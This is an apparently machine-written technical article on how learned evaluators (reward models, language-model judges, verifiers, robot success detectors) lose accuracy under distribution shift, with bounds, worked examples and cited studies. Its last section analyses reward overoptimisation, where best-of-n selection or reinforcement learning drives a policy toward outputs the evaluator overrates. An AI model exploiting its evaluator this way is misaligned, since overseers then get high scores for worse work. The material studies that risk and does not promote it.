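# Learned evaluators under distribution shift, and checking outputs compared with learning a distribution

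## What a learned evaluator is and what its test accuracy promises

A learned evaluator is a model trained on examples to score another system's outputs, or to accept some and reject the rest. The system that produces the outputs, here called the generator, can be a language model that writes answers or a program that steers a robot arm. Developers use learned evaluators when there are too many outputs for people to read or watch. For example, a single robot-learning experiment can yield thousands of recorded attempts. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists how developers use a model's verdicts on these attempts: as the reward that trains the robot, a filter on training data, a way to rank controllers, or the signal to try again. According to the paper, developers typically use the verdict "as though it were ground truth".

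Before using an evaluator this way, developers usually test it on labelled examples that were not in its training data and report how often it was right. How well that figure predicts the evaluator's accuracy in use depends on where the examples came from.

### Four kinds of evaluator

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for better answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a typical one. It was built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters, by adding a linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into a single score. It was then trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where human annotators had preferred one of the two.

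A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that reads an output and written grading instructions, then replies with a verdict in words. Often it has not been trained to grade, so its verdicts are based on general training text that few of its users could describe. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design software specifications, judges mark each criterion on a list as satisfied or not. Two human reviewers labelled 852 criteria across 28 of the responses. A single judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria on average, and the two humans agreed with each other on 89.6%.

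Step-by-step graders, or process reward models, score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), covers one that Lightman and colleagues trained on PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions with individual steps labelled by people. When it chose among 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the final answer was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model that scored whole solutions. An evaluator that judges only whether an output or a step is correct is a learned verifier. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), defines a verifier as a function that takes a problem and the steps so far and returns YES if the latest step is a legitimate inference. A solution passes if every step gets a YES.

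A success detector estimates whether a physical task was completed. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a detector of the same name that takes an instruction, such as "Insert the colourful ring into the central wooden peg", along with ten video frames of the attempt and the final frame from any other cameras. It returns a probability of success, which was 0.995 for one successful attempt.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

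Annotators who compare two answers supply an order and no marks, so training has to turn many such orderings into a score. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the model sets the probability that people prefer A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The loss for one pair is −log P, where P is the probability assigned to the answer people preferred, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The gap is 1.5, so P(A over B) is 0.82. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator chose B, P is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is also larger in the second case, 0.82 against 0.18, so a pair pushes on the scores about four and a half times as hard when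 its order is wrong as when it is right.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the loss provides no basis for comparing scores across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes the training as "logistic regression on reward differences" and the result as a proxy. It recommends testing a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, by its calibration (whether responses it gives an 80% chance of being preferred are preferred 80% of the time), and by what happens when the model is used.

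### Two error rates behind one accuracy figure

An evaluator that accepts or rejects outputs has two error rates. Its false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. A scoring model also has these rates once someone sets a threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold can only lower the false acceptance rate and raise the false rejection rate.

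Overall accuracy doesn't show how an evaluator's errors divide between accepting bad answers and rejecting good ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a language-model judge of legal answers with human raters, and the two agree in 88.3% of cases. Both call the answer correct in 61.2% of cases and incorrect in 27.1%. The judge alone approves in 0.9% of cases and alone refuses in 10.8%. Of the 28% of answers that the raters called incorrect, the judge approved 3.2% (the false acceptance rate). Of the 72% they called correct, it refused 15% (the false rejection rate). If the judge had instead wrongly approved 10.8% of cases and wrongly refused 0.9%, agreement would still be 88.3%, but false acceptance would be 39% and false rejection about 1%, making the judge close to useless as a filter on legal advice.

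Balanced accuracy, which the robotics work uses, is the average of the share of good outputs the evaluator accepts and the share of bad outputs it rejects. A coin flip scores 50% whatever the mix of good and bad outputs.

### The guarantee and the words that carry it

Learning theory has a standard answer to the question of how many examples are enough. Take a finite class H of candidate rules, at least one of which makes no mistakes, and pick any rule in H that fits all the labelled examples. Balcan and colleagues prove the result for learned verifiers: with

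(1/ε) (log|H| + log(1/δ))

examples, the chosen rule has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

To prove the formula, let D be the distribution that the examples come from. A rule that errs on a share ε or more of D is right on one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and on all m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−εm). H contains at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them is right on all m examples is at most |H| exp(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

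With a million candidate rules, a target error of 5% and a 1% chance of an unlucky sample, the formula gives 20 × (13.8 + 4.6), or 369 examples. Cutting the target error to 1% raises the count to 1,843. Keeping the 5% target but having a million times as many candidate rules raises it only to 645, because the count grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

For a large neural network, even the logarithm is enormous. For a model with 72 billion 16-bit parameters, the formula requires some 16 trillion examples at the 5% target, and no setting of those parameters is guaranteed to be perfect. Developers rely on a held-out test instead. For one fixed evaluator and n fresh, independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true error, with probability at least 1 − δ. With a thousand examples, the measured error is within about 4.3 percentage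 points of the true error at 95% confidence, however large the network is.

Both results apply only to the distribution the examples came from. Balcan and colleagues assume training examples "drawn i.i.d. from D", that is, independently and all from one distribution, and they promise small error "over D", the same distribution. The theorem holds for every D, and the developer need not know what D looks like, but it covers the deployment distribution (the probabilities with which examples occur where the evaluator is used) only if that equals the training distribution. The held-out test has the same limit, since its examples usually come from the same collection as the training data.

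Error over D is also an average, so a rule with 1% error may be wrong on every example of some type that makes up 1% of D. If that type becomes common in use, the error grows with it, by amounts that the next section bounds. Using the evaluator can itself cause such a shift. Balcan and colleagues describe a language model that is told which step the verifier rejected, replaces it, and tries again until an attempt passes. They note that the later attempts "may now be out-of-distribution".

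### What can change between training and use

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution. If x is an output together with its prompt, and y is the correct verdict on it, their joint probability factors as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) tabulates the three usual kinds of shift. Each changes one factor in one of these products while the other stays the same.

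In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the right verdict for any given input, does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. In AI grading, the new inputs often come from a new kind of author. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in German law, tests whether a language-model judge could replace a human reviewer. Measured against one expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written solutions but failed on model-written ones. The correlation between its marks and the human marks for correctness of the result fell from 0.76 to 0.62. German law was the same for both sets, so the right verdict on a given solution did not depend on who wrote it. There were few reviewers, so the pass and the fail are only indications.

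Robots offer larger samples. RoboJev reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new recordings from a robot set-up that its training data included, and 78.2% on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside its robot training data. The general model that Chen started from scored 88.1% and 79.4% on the same two sets, so the special training added seven points on the familiar set-up but did not improve accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. Chen had looked at the test sets during development, so the figures may be too high. Navasardyan and colleagues found a similar pattern across 14 data sources and 13 detectors. The best detector averaged 77% balanced accuracy, and all five specialised detectors that could be compared with the general models they were built on did worse than those models.

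Label shift is a change in the base rate p(y), the share of outputs that are good, while good and bad outputs each look the same as before. The evaluator's two error rates then stay the same, but the chance that a given verdict is correct changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with a false acceptance rate of 0.3 and a false rejection rate of 0.1. If 75% of answers are correct, the judge approves 75% of them, and 90% of the approved answers are correct. If a weaker generator gets only 25% of answers correct, the same judge approves 45% of them, and half of the approved answers are wrong.

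We can correct the overall pass rate by subtracting the false acceptance rate from the observed pass rate and dividing the result by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Here, (0.45 − 0.3) / 0.6 gives back 0.25. Lee and colleagues show that this correction still works when the base rate changes, unlike several rival methods. But it needs error rates that hold for the new data, and covariate shift can change those. RoboJev's two test sets also differ in base rate, with 41% and 57% successes, but a change in base rate alone does not affect balanced accuracy, so the 17-point drop must have another cause.

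The correct verdict can also change while the inputs stay the same, so that p(y|x) shifts. This is called concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the examples of diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the names of soft drinks across the United States. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found concept shift in the answer keys of five popular question sets. One key from 2023 still listed China as the most populated country, so a language model that answered India was marked wrong. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to time-sensitive questions no longer matched the facts that the researchers retrieved (human checkers found the retrieval sound in about 90% of cases). An evaluator trained on one of these keys would learn the same outdated answers.

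### Learning a distribution, recognising good outputs, checking one output

All of this concerns evaluators that learn from data. "Checking outputs" can mean any of three tasks, and whether it has the same problem depends on which one is meant. Programs that sort a list of numbers illustrate the difference.

One task is to learn the distribution of sorting programs that people write. A model that does this well has to match how often people choose each algorithm, what they name their variables, where they put comments and which bugs they leave in. It can then write programs like theirs. Many such models can also serve as a probability evaluator, a procedure that returns the probability the distribution gives to a particular program. That probability measures how typical the program is, not whether it sorts correctly.

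Learning to recognise correct programs is a different task. The developer collects programs labelled correct or incorrect and trains an evaluator to reproduce the labels. The evaluator can ignore variable names and comments, since every program that sorts belongs to the same class. Liu and colleagues describe CodeScaler, one such evaluator for code in general, which ranks candidate programs without running them and takes much less time than running tests. The guarantee above applies to this task, under the same condition on D.

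Finally, we can check a single program against a specification, which is a written rule that represents what we want. For sorting, the rule is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, in ascending order. An exact checker runs the program on a list, with a time limit in case it never stops, and tests whether the output satisfies the rule. It needs no training data, and its verdict on that list does not depend on who or what wrote the program.

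Two programs show how the tasks differ. The first turns the list into a set and sorts the set, which silently drops repeated numbers. The code is short and resembles a lot of human code, so a probability evaluator may rate it highly, and a learned evaluator may accept it if few of its training programs failed in this way. An exact checker that tries all 120 orderings of the numbers 1 to 5 will also pass it, because none of those lists repeats a number. If the checker also tries the list 3, 1, 3, the program returns 1, 3 and the checker rejects it. The second program is a long machine-made chain of compare-and-swap steps with meaningless variable names, and it sorts every list of five numbers correctly. Almost no one would write it, so its probability is close to zero, and a learned evaluator's training data may have contained nothing like it. The exact checker runs it on lists of five numbers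 and accepts it.

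## How errors grow when the data change

A held-out test measures an evaluator's average error over the training distribution. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in that distribution, q(x) its probability in the deployment distribution, and e(x) the chance that the evaluator's verdict on x is wrong. Under covariate shift e(x) stays the same, because both the evaluator and the right verdict on x stay the same. The two error rates are then

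training error = Σ p(x) e(x)

deployment error = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · e(x).

The last step multiplies and divides each term by p(x), so it works only where p(x) is above zero. It expresses deployment error as training error with each input reweighted by q(x)/p(x), its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training. If M is the largest ratio, deployment error is at most M times training error.

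Suppose a judge of mathematical solutions is wrong on half of the solutions that use an unusual method and on 1% of all others. If 2% of the training data use the method, the judge's error rate is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2%. If a new generator uses the method in 60% of its solutions, the same judge's error rate rises to 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.01, or about 30%.

In a test on 1,000 solutions from the training distribution, this judge would make about 20 mistakes, half of them on the 20 or so solutions that use the method. A developer who looked only at the total would see 98% accuracy. The largest ratio is 0.60/0.02 = 30, so the bound on deployment error is 59%. The error would reach that bound if all the judge's mistakes fell on the unusual method, and would be 0.8% if none did. Even a developer who knew exactly how the data would change could not tell from the overall accuracy where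 in that range the error would fall.

### Reweighting test results, and where it fails

A developer who knows the ratio can try to estimate deployment error from the old test examples by multiplying each mistake by its ratio before averaging. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the estimate is right on average but that a single estimate can be very unreliable. In the example above, an ordinary test on 1,000 solutions has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of 9.4 points because it depends almost entirely on about 20 solutions, each with a weight of 30. Reducing the standard error to 0.4 points would take about 460 times as many test examples.

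The guarantees weaken in the same way. When the ratio has a maximum M, Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but its margin is M times as wide. For 1,000 examples and M = 30, the margin grows from 4.3 points to 129, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't vary by more than 100 points. Cortes and colleagues prove a better bound that depends mainly on the average of the squared ratio over the training data. That average is about 18 here, and the margin falls to 39 points.

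The average is also a fairer measure than the maximum of how far apart two distributions are. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves of the same width, one centred on 0 and the other on 0.05. They are nearly identical, yet the ratio between them has no maximum, since it keeps growing in the tail, where almost no data fall. The average squared ratio is 1.0025, so reweighting would work well.

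Importance weighting works badly when the deployment data are much more spread out than the training data. For bell curves, Cortes and colleagues calculate that the average squared weight is finite only if the training curve is more than about 0.71 times as wide as the deployment curve. They also trained classifiers on either side of that threshold. When the training curve was 0.75 times as wide, the error fell quickly as the training set grew. When it was 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples, because a few extreme points carried most of the weight.

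All of this assumes that the developer knows the ratio. Usually the developer has to estimate it from samples of unlabelled inputs, and Shalizi points out in his notes that this is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard for inputs with many dimensions. Most theory has assumed that the ratio is bounded or known exactly. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) drops both assumptions. Its method estimates a relative version of the ratio from unlabelled inputs, cuts off the extreme values and converts the result back to the original ratio. The paper also proves how fast the estimate converges.

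No estimate of the ratio helps with inputs missing from the training data, because there are no examples to weight by it. If 10% of deployment inputs are of a kind that never occurred in training, the evaluator could be right or wrong on all of them without changing any test result on the old data.

Rare inputs can also be missing from a particular sample. If the unusual method had made up 0.02% of the training distribution instead of 2%, a sample of 1,000 would have an 82% chance of containing no examples of it. The reweighted estimate from a sample without any would be about 0.4%, while the true deployment error is 30%. The only warning would be that the weights average 0.4 instead of 1.

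### A bound that does not need the ratio

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that still applies when some deployment inputs never occurred in training. Let H be the set of rules that the evaluator could have learned. For every rule h in H,

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½ d + λ.

The quantity d measures the difference between the two distributions by how often rules in H disagree with each other. Any two rules have one rate of disagreement on training inputs and another on deployment inputs. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules. In the example of the unusual method, two rules that differ only on solutions using the method disagree on 2% of training inputs and 60% of deployment inputs. If H contains such a pair, ½ d is 0.58. The bound is then 60% plus λ, about as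 loose as the 59% from the largest ratio.

The advantage of d is that it ignores changes that do not affect the rules. For example, if every rule in H ignores variable names, a generator that names variables differently does not increase d, even though the ratio q(x)/p(x) may be very large or undefined.

λ is the error of the best single rule on both distributions. More exactly, for each rule in H add its training error to its deployment error, and λ is the smallest of these sums. If λ is large, no rule in H does well on both, and good performance in training is no reason to expect good performance in use. This term also allows for concept shift, since the bound does not assume that the right verdict on an input stays the same.

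The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h\*. Whenever h is wrong on a deployment input, either h\* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so the deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of h\* plus the rate at which the rules disagree in deployment. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most ½ d. The rules can disagree in training only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the training and deployment errors of h\*.

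Developers can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The fewer mistakes the best such classifier makes, the larger d is. The estimate has a margin of error that grows with the VC dimension of H (the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way). With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 2, which is too large to be useful because an error rate can't exceed 1. So for large neural networks, the bound shows what deployment error depends on but doesn't give a usable number. Measuring λ also requires labelled deployment data.

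### What unlabelled deployment data cannot settle

Unlabelled outputs from a new generator are easy to collect, but they cannot replace labels without further assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* for a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data, however much of each it has. Covariate shift with a small d is not enough to guarantee success, and neither is covariate shift with a small λ. In both cases, every learning method has some task on which its deployment error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

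One construction puts all inputs on a line. The training inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and the right verdict on each is "reject". The deployment inputs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on. Each rule in H accepts everything below some threshold and rejects the rest. Every interval contains nearly the same share of both sets, so d is tiny. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no input occurs in both sets. The learner receives the same data whether the right verdict on every deployment input is "reject" or "accept", so any rule it chooses does badly in one of the two cases.

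Reweighting can even increase the error. Suppose an evaluator accepts inputs below a threshold and rejects those above it. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right verdict is "accept" everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9. The best threshold for the training data is 0.7, which wrongly rejects the inputs above 0.9. If all deployment inputs lie above 0.9, reweighting the training data to match them moves the threshold to 1, so the evaluator accepts everything. This cuts the error from 100% to 0 if the right verdict above 0.9 is still "accept", but raises it from 0 to 100% if the right verdict there has become "reject". The second case is a concept shift, but the theorem's proof combines this example with the interleaved points above so that covariate shift holds in both cases.

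These are worst cases, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that adaptation to new data clearly works in practice. When d and λ are both small, the earlier bound guarantees it, even for a learner that ignores the deployment data. But only knowledge of the task or labels can justify assuming that λ is small. Even a few labels can help a lot. One labelled input above 0.9 would show which of the two cases applies. Among 100 labelled solutions from the new generator, the judge of mathematical solutions would make about 30 mistakes, compared with the 2 expected from its test score.

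### When only the base rate changes

Label shift leaves the evaluator's two error rates alone, but the share of accepted outputs that are good can collapse. If π is the base rate, a is the share of good outputs that the evaluator accepts and f is the false acceptance rate, then

share of accepted outputs that are good = πa / (πa + (1 − π)f).

An evaluator might accept 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. If half of all outputs are good, it correctly accepts 45% of all outputs and wrongly accepts 2.5%, so about 95% of accepted outputs are good. If only 1% of outputs are good, it correctly accepts 0.9% and wrongly accepts 4.95%, so about 15% of accepted outputs are good. This matters most on hard problems, where good outputs are rare.

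Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is good by a/f, here 18, so odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. For 95% of accepted outputs to be good when the base rate is 1%, the evaluator would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of its current rate. Confirming such a low rate would require testing the evaluator on thousands of bad outputs.

The base rate of the test set can also decide which evaluator looks better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that flag rule-breaking answers, on 1,000 answers of which 8.3% broke the rules. Judge A flagged 76% of the violations and 15% of the harmless answers. Judge B flagged 57% and 8%. Judge B had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%. But if half the answers had been violations, the same rates would have given judge A an accuracy of 80.5% and judge B 74.5%.

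Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which favours judge A, because developers often use judges to compare models. The difference a judge measures between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by J, the share of violations it flags minus the share of harmless answers it flags. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy shrinks the difference less. But judge B is the better choice for a developer who needs most flagged answers to be real violations, because it flags violations at about 7 times the rate it flags harmless answers, compared with about 5 times for judge A.

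In practice, a judge's error rates usually change when the generator changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether the error rates used in Lee and colleagues' correction carry over from one model's answers to another's. The language model Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, where it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics questions, the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

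The correction divides by J, so at a J of 0.09 an error of one point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of more than ten points in the corrected rate. In the biology case, reusing one model's error rates for the other reversed a comparison, so that the worse model appeared better with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before using any correction, although this requires some of the labels that reuse was meant to avoid.

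### Why evaluators with equal test scores come apart

Training data determine an evaluator's verdicts only for the kinds of cases they cover. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a paper on teaching robots from demonstrations, gives the example of a person showing a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The demonstrations fit both the intended rule, "keep liquids away from anything that water would damage", and the rule "avoid laptops". Both rules score perfectly on more demonstrations of the same kind, but they disagree when the robot carries a dry sponge past a laptop or a glass of water past a phone.

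The ratio M from the start of this section limits how far such rules can diverge. Two evaluators that are each wrong on 2% of training inputs can disagree on at most 4% of them, since at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. In deployment, they can disagree on up to M times that share of inputs. Nothing limits their disagreement on inputs that never occurred in training.

Chance alone can decide which of the rules that fit the training data an evaluator learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed this for BERT, an early language model. The experiment took five copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, and trained each one 20 times on the same tasks with different seeds. The resulting models varied substantially in how heavily they relied on particular shortcuts, such as stereotypes.

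Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, repeated the exercise with reward models. They trained 25 for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, agreed with human preferences between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of those choices may have been near-ties, but reward models from other pretraining seeds also scored the chosen summaries markedly lower than the model that had chosen them, and larger models did not close the gap. Picking the top-scoring output also causes distribution shift, which the next section covers.

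### Explicit and implicit reward models

Design choices can have the same effect as random seeds. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model that start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. An explicit reward model has an added scoring layer, like the one in Nemotron-Cascade. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score for an answer y to a prompt x is

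β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained language model gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before training, and β is a positive constant. The score is high if training has made the answer more probable. In the terms of the previous section, an implicit reward model is a learned evaluator made from two probability evaluators.

The researchers trained both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences about general chat, and tested on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, on the same pairs with the answers paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. In a second experiment, they trained on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. They used a different set of mathematics problems as the change of wording, and chat and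 code as the change of subject. The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

| Training set | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Changed subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
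| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Changed subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The two kinds of model differ in accuracy by a tenth of a point on held-out RewardMATH pairs. The gap grows to 47 points when the mathematics is worded differently, and the implicit models then perform close to chance.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of wording alone. The researchers wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement when the answers were paraphrased.

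Razin and colleagues explain this by calculating how one training step on a pair changes the score of another answer, under the simplifying assumption that the network's internal states stay fixed. For an explicit model, the other answer's score rises if its internal state is more similar to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. Internal states largely reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer rises too. For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the two answers share tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). If a paraphrase uses different tokens that would have been plausible in the same places, its score can fall when the preferred answer's score rises.

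A language model computes a number for each token from the internal state and a list of weights belonging to that token, then turns these numbers into probabilities. If answers are one token long, with "yes" preferred and "no" rejected, the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between their two numbers, so training changes only the weights for "yes" and "no". The numbers for "sure" and "never" stay the same. Their probabilities may change, but by the same factor, so their implicit scores remain equal however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model's accuracy on such unseen answers is exactly 50%, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if the internal states separate agreement from disagreement.

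The researchers also found evidence against another explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The idea is plausible because raising an implicit model's score for an answer means raising the probability that the language model writes it. To test it, they trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, but never produced a correct route. This is possible because the score depends on the ratio of two probabilities. Raising a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to three in a billion can be enough for the model to recognise it, though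 the model will still almost never write it.

Sensitivity to tokens does not explain the results when the subject changes. Implicit models trained on chat did ten points better than explicit ones on mathematics and code, but after training on mathematics, both kinds were close to guessing on chat and code. Razin and colleagues suspect that other factors are involved and do not settle when and why implicit models do better. A developer choosing between the two kinds would therefore need to know which sort of change to expect, which can't be learned from accuracy on held-out pairs.

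## What happens when a system is selected or trained on the evaluator's score

An evaluator's own scores can cause distribution shift. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring outputs, or trains the generator to score higher, changes which outputs reach users. More of them are good, because the evaluator is usually right, but more are also outputs that the evaluator overrates, since those score well too.

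### Choosing the best of n outputs

In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces n outputs for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score equals the quality for 999 outputs in a thousand. The remaining one in a thousand has a quality of 0 but scores about 2. This evaluator ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so it would do very well on a held-out test.

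A sample of n outputs contains at least one overrated output with probability 1 − 0.999^n, and in that case an overrated output is selected. Otherwise, the selected output is the best of n correctly scored outputs, and its quality averages n/(n + 1).

| n | Chance that the winner is overrated | Average quality of the winner | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 | 1.4 |
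| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 5.9 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 7.5 |

Quality peaks at n = 31. As n increases further, more of the samples contain overrated outputs, while the best correctly scored output has almost no room to improve. The average winning score keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress.

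The largest-ratio bound from the previous section applies here with M = n, because an output can win only if at least one of the n draws produced it. The winner's chance of being overrated is therefore at most n times 0.1%. In the example, the chance is very close to that limit while n is small.

The last column measures how far selection has moved the distribution. If p(y) is the original probability of output y and q(y) its probability after selection, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

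KL = Σ q(y) log( q(y)/p(y) ),

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, let u be the share of original outputs that score below a given output. For one random output, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's u is below v only if all n values are, which has probability v^n, so the winner's u has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winners, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. It assumes that no two outputs tie, and it holds however good or bad the evaluator is.

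### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning changes the generator, which is called the policy in this setting. At each step, the policy produces some outputs, the evaluator scores them, and training makes those with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable. The next step samples from the changed policy, so small shifts accumulate.

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Training then aims to maximise

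average score − b × KL,

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does this best is a tilted version of the original:

q\*(y) = p(y) exp(s(y)/b) / Z,

where s(y) is the score and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute the definition of q\* into the KL divergence between any policy q and q\*. After rearranging, the quantity to maximise equals b log Z − b × KL(q, q\*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is largest, at zero, when q is q\*.

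Tilting multiplies the odds of one output against another by exp(score gap/b), where b is the penalty strength. In the example, an overrated output scores at least 1 more than any output that isn't overrated, so setting b to 0.1 multiplies its odds against each of those by at least e^10, or about 22,000. Overrated outputs make up 0.4% of the tilted policy's outputs when b is 1, 43% when b is 0.2 and 99.5% when b is 0.1.

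At b = 0.2 the divergence is only 2.6 nats. Best-of-37 has the same divergence, but its winner is overrated less than 4% of the time. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether an overrated output scores 2 or 2,000. Tilting uses the size of the score, so the more an evaluator overrates an output, the faster that output comes to dominate the distribution.

### Curves that rise and then fall

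*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers rises and then falls as the model is optimised against a learned reward model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and tracked the policy's gold score.

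With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats.

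Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, because training also changes the policy in ways that do not affect the score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

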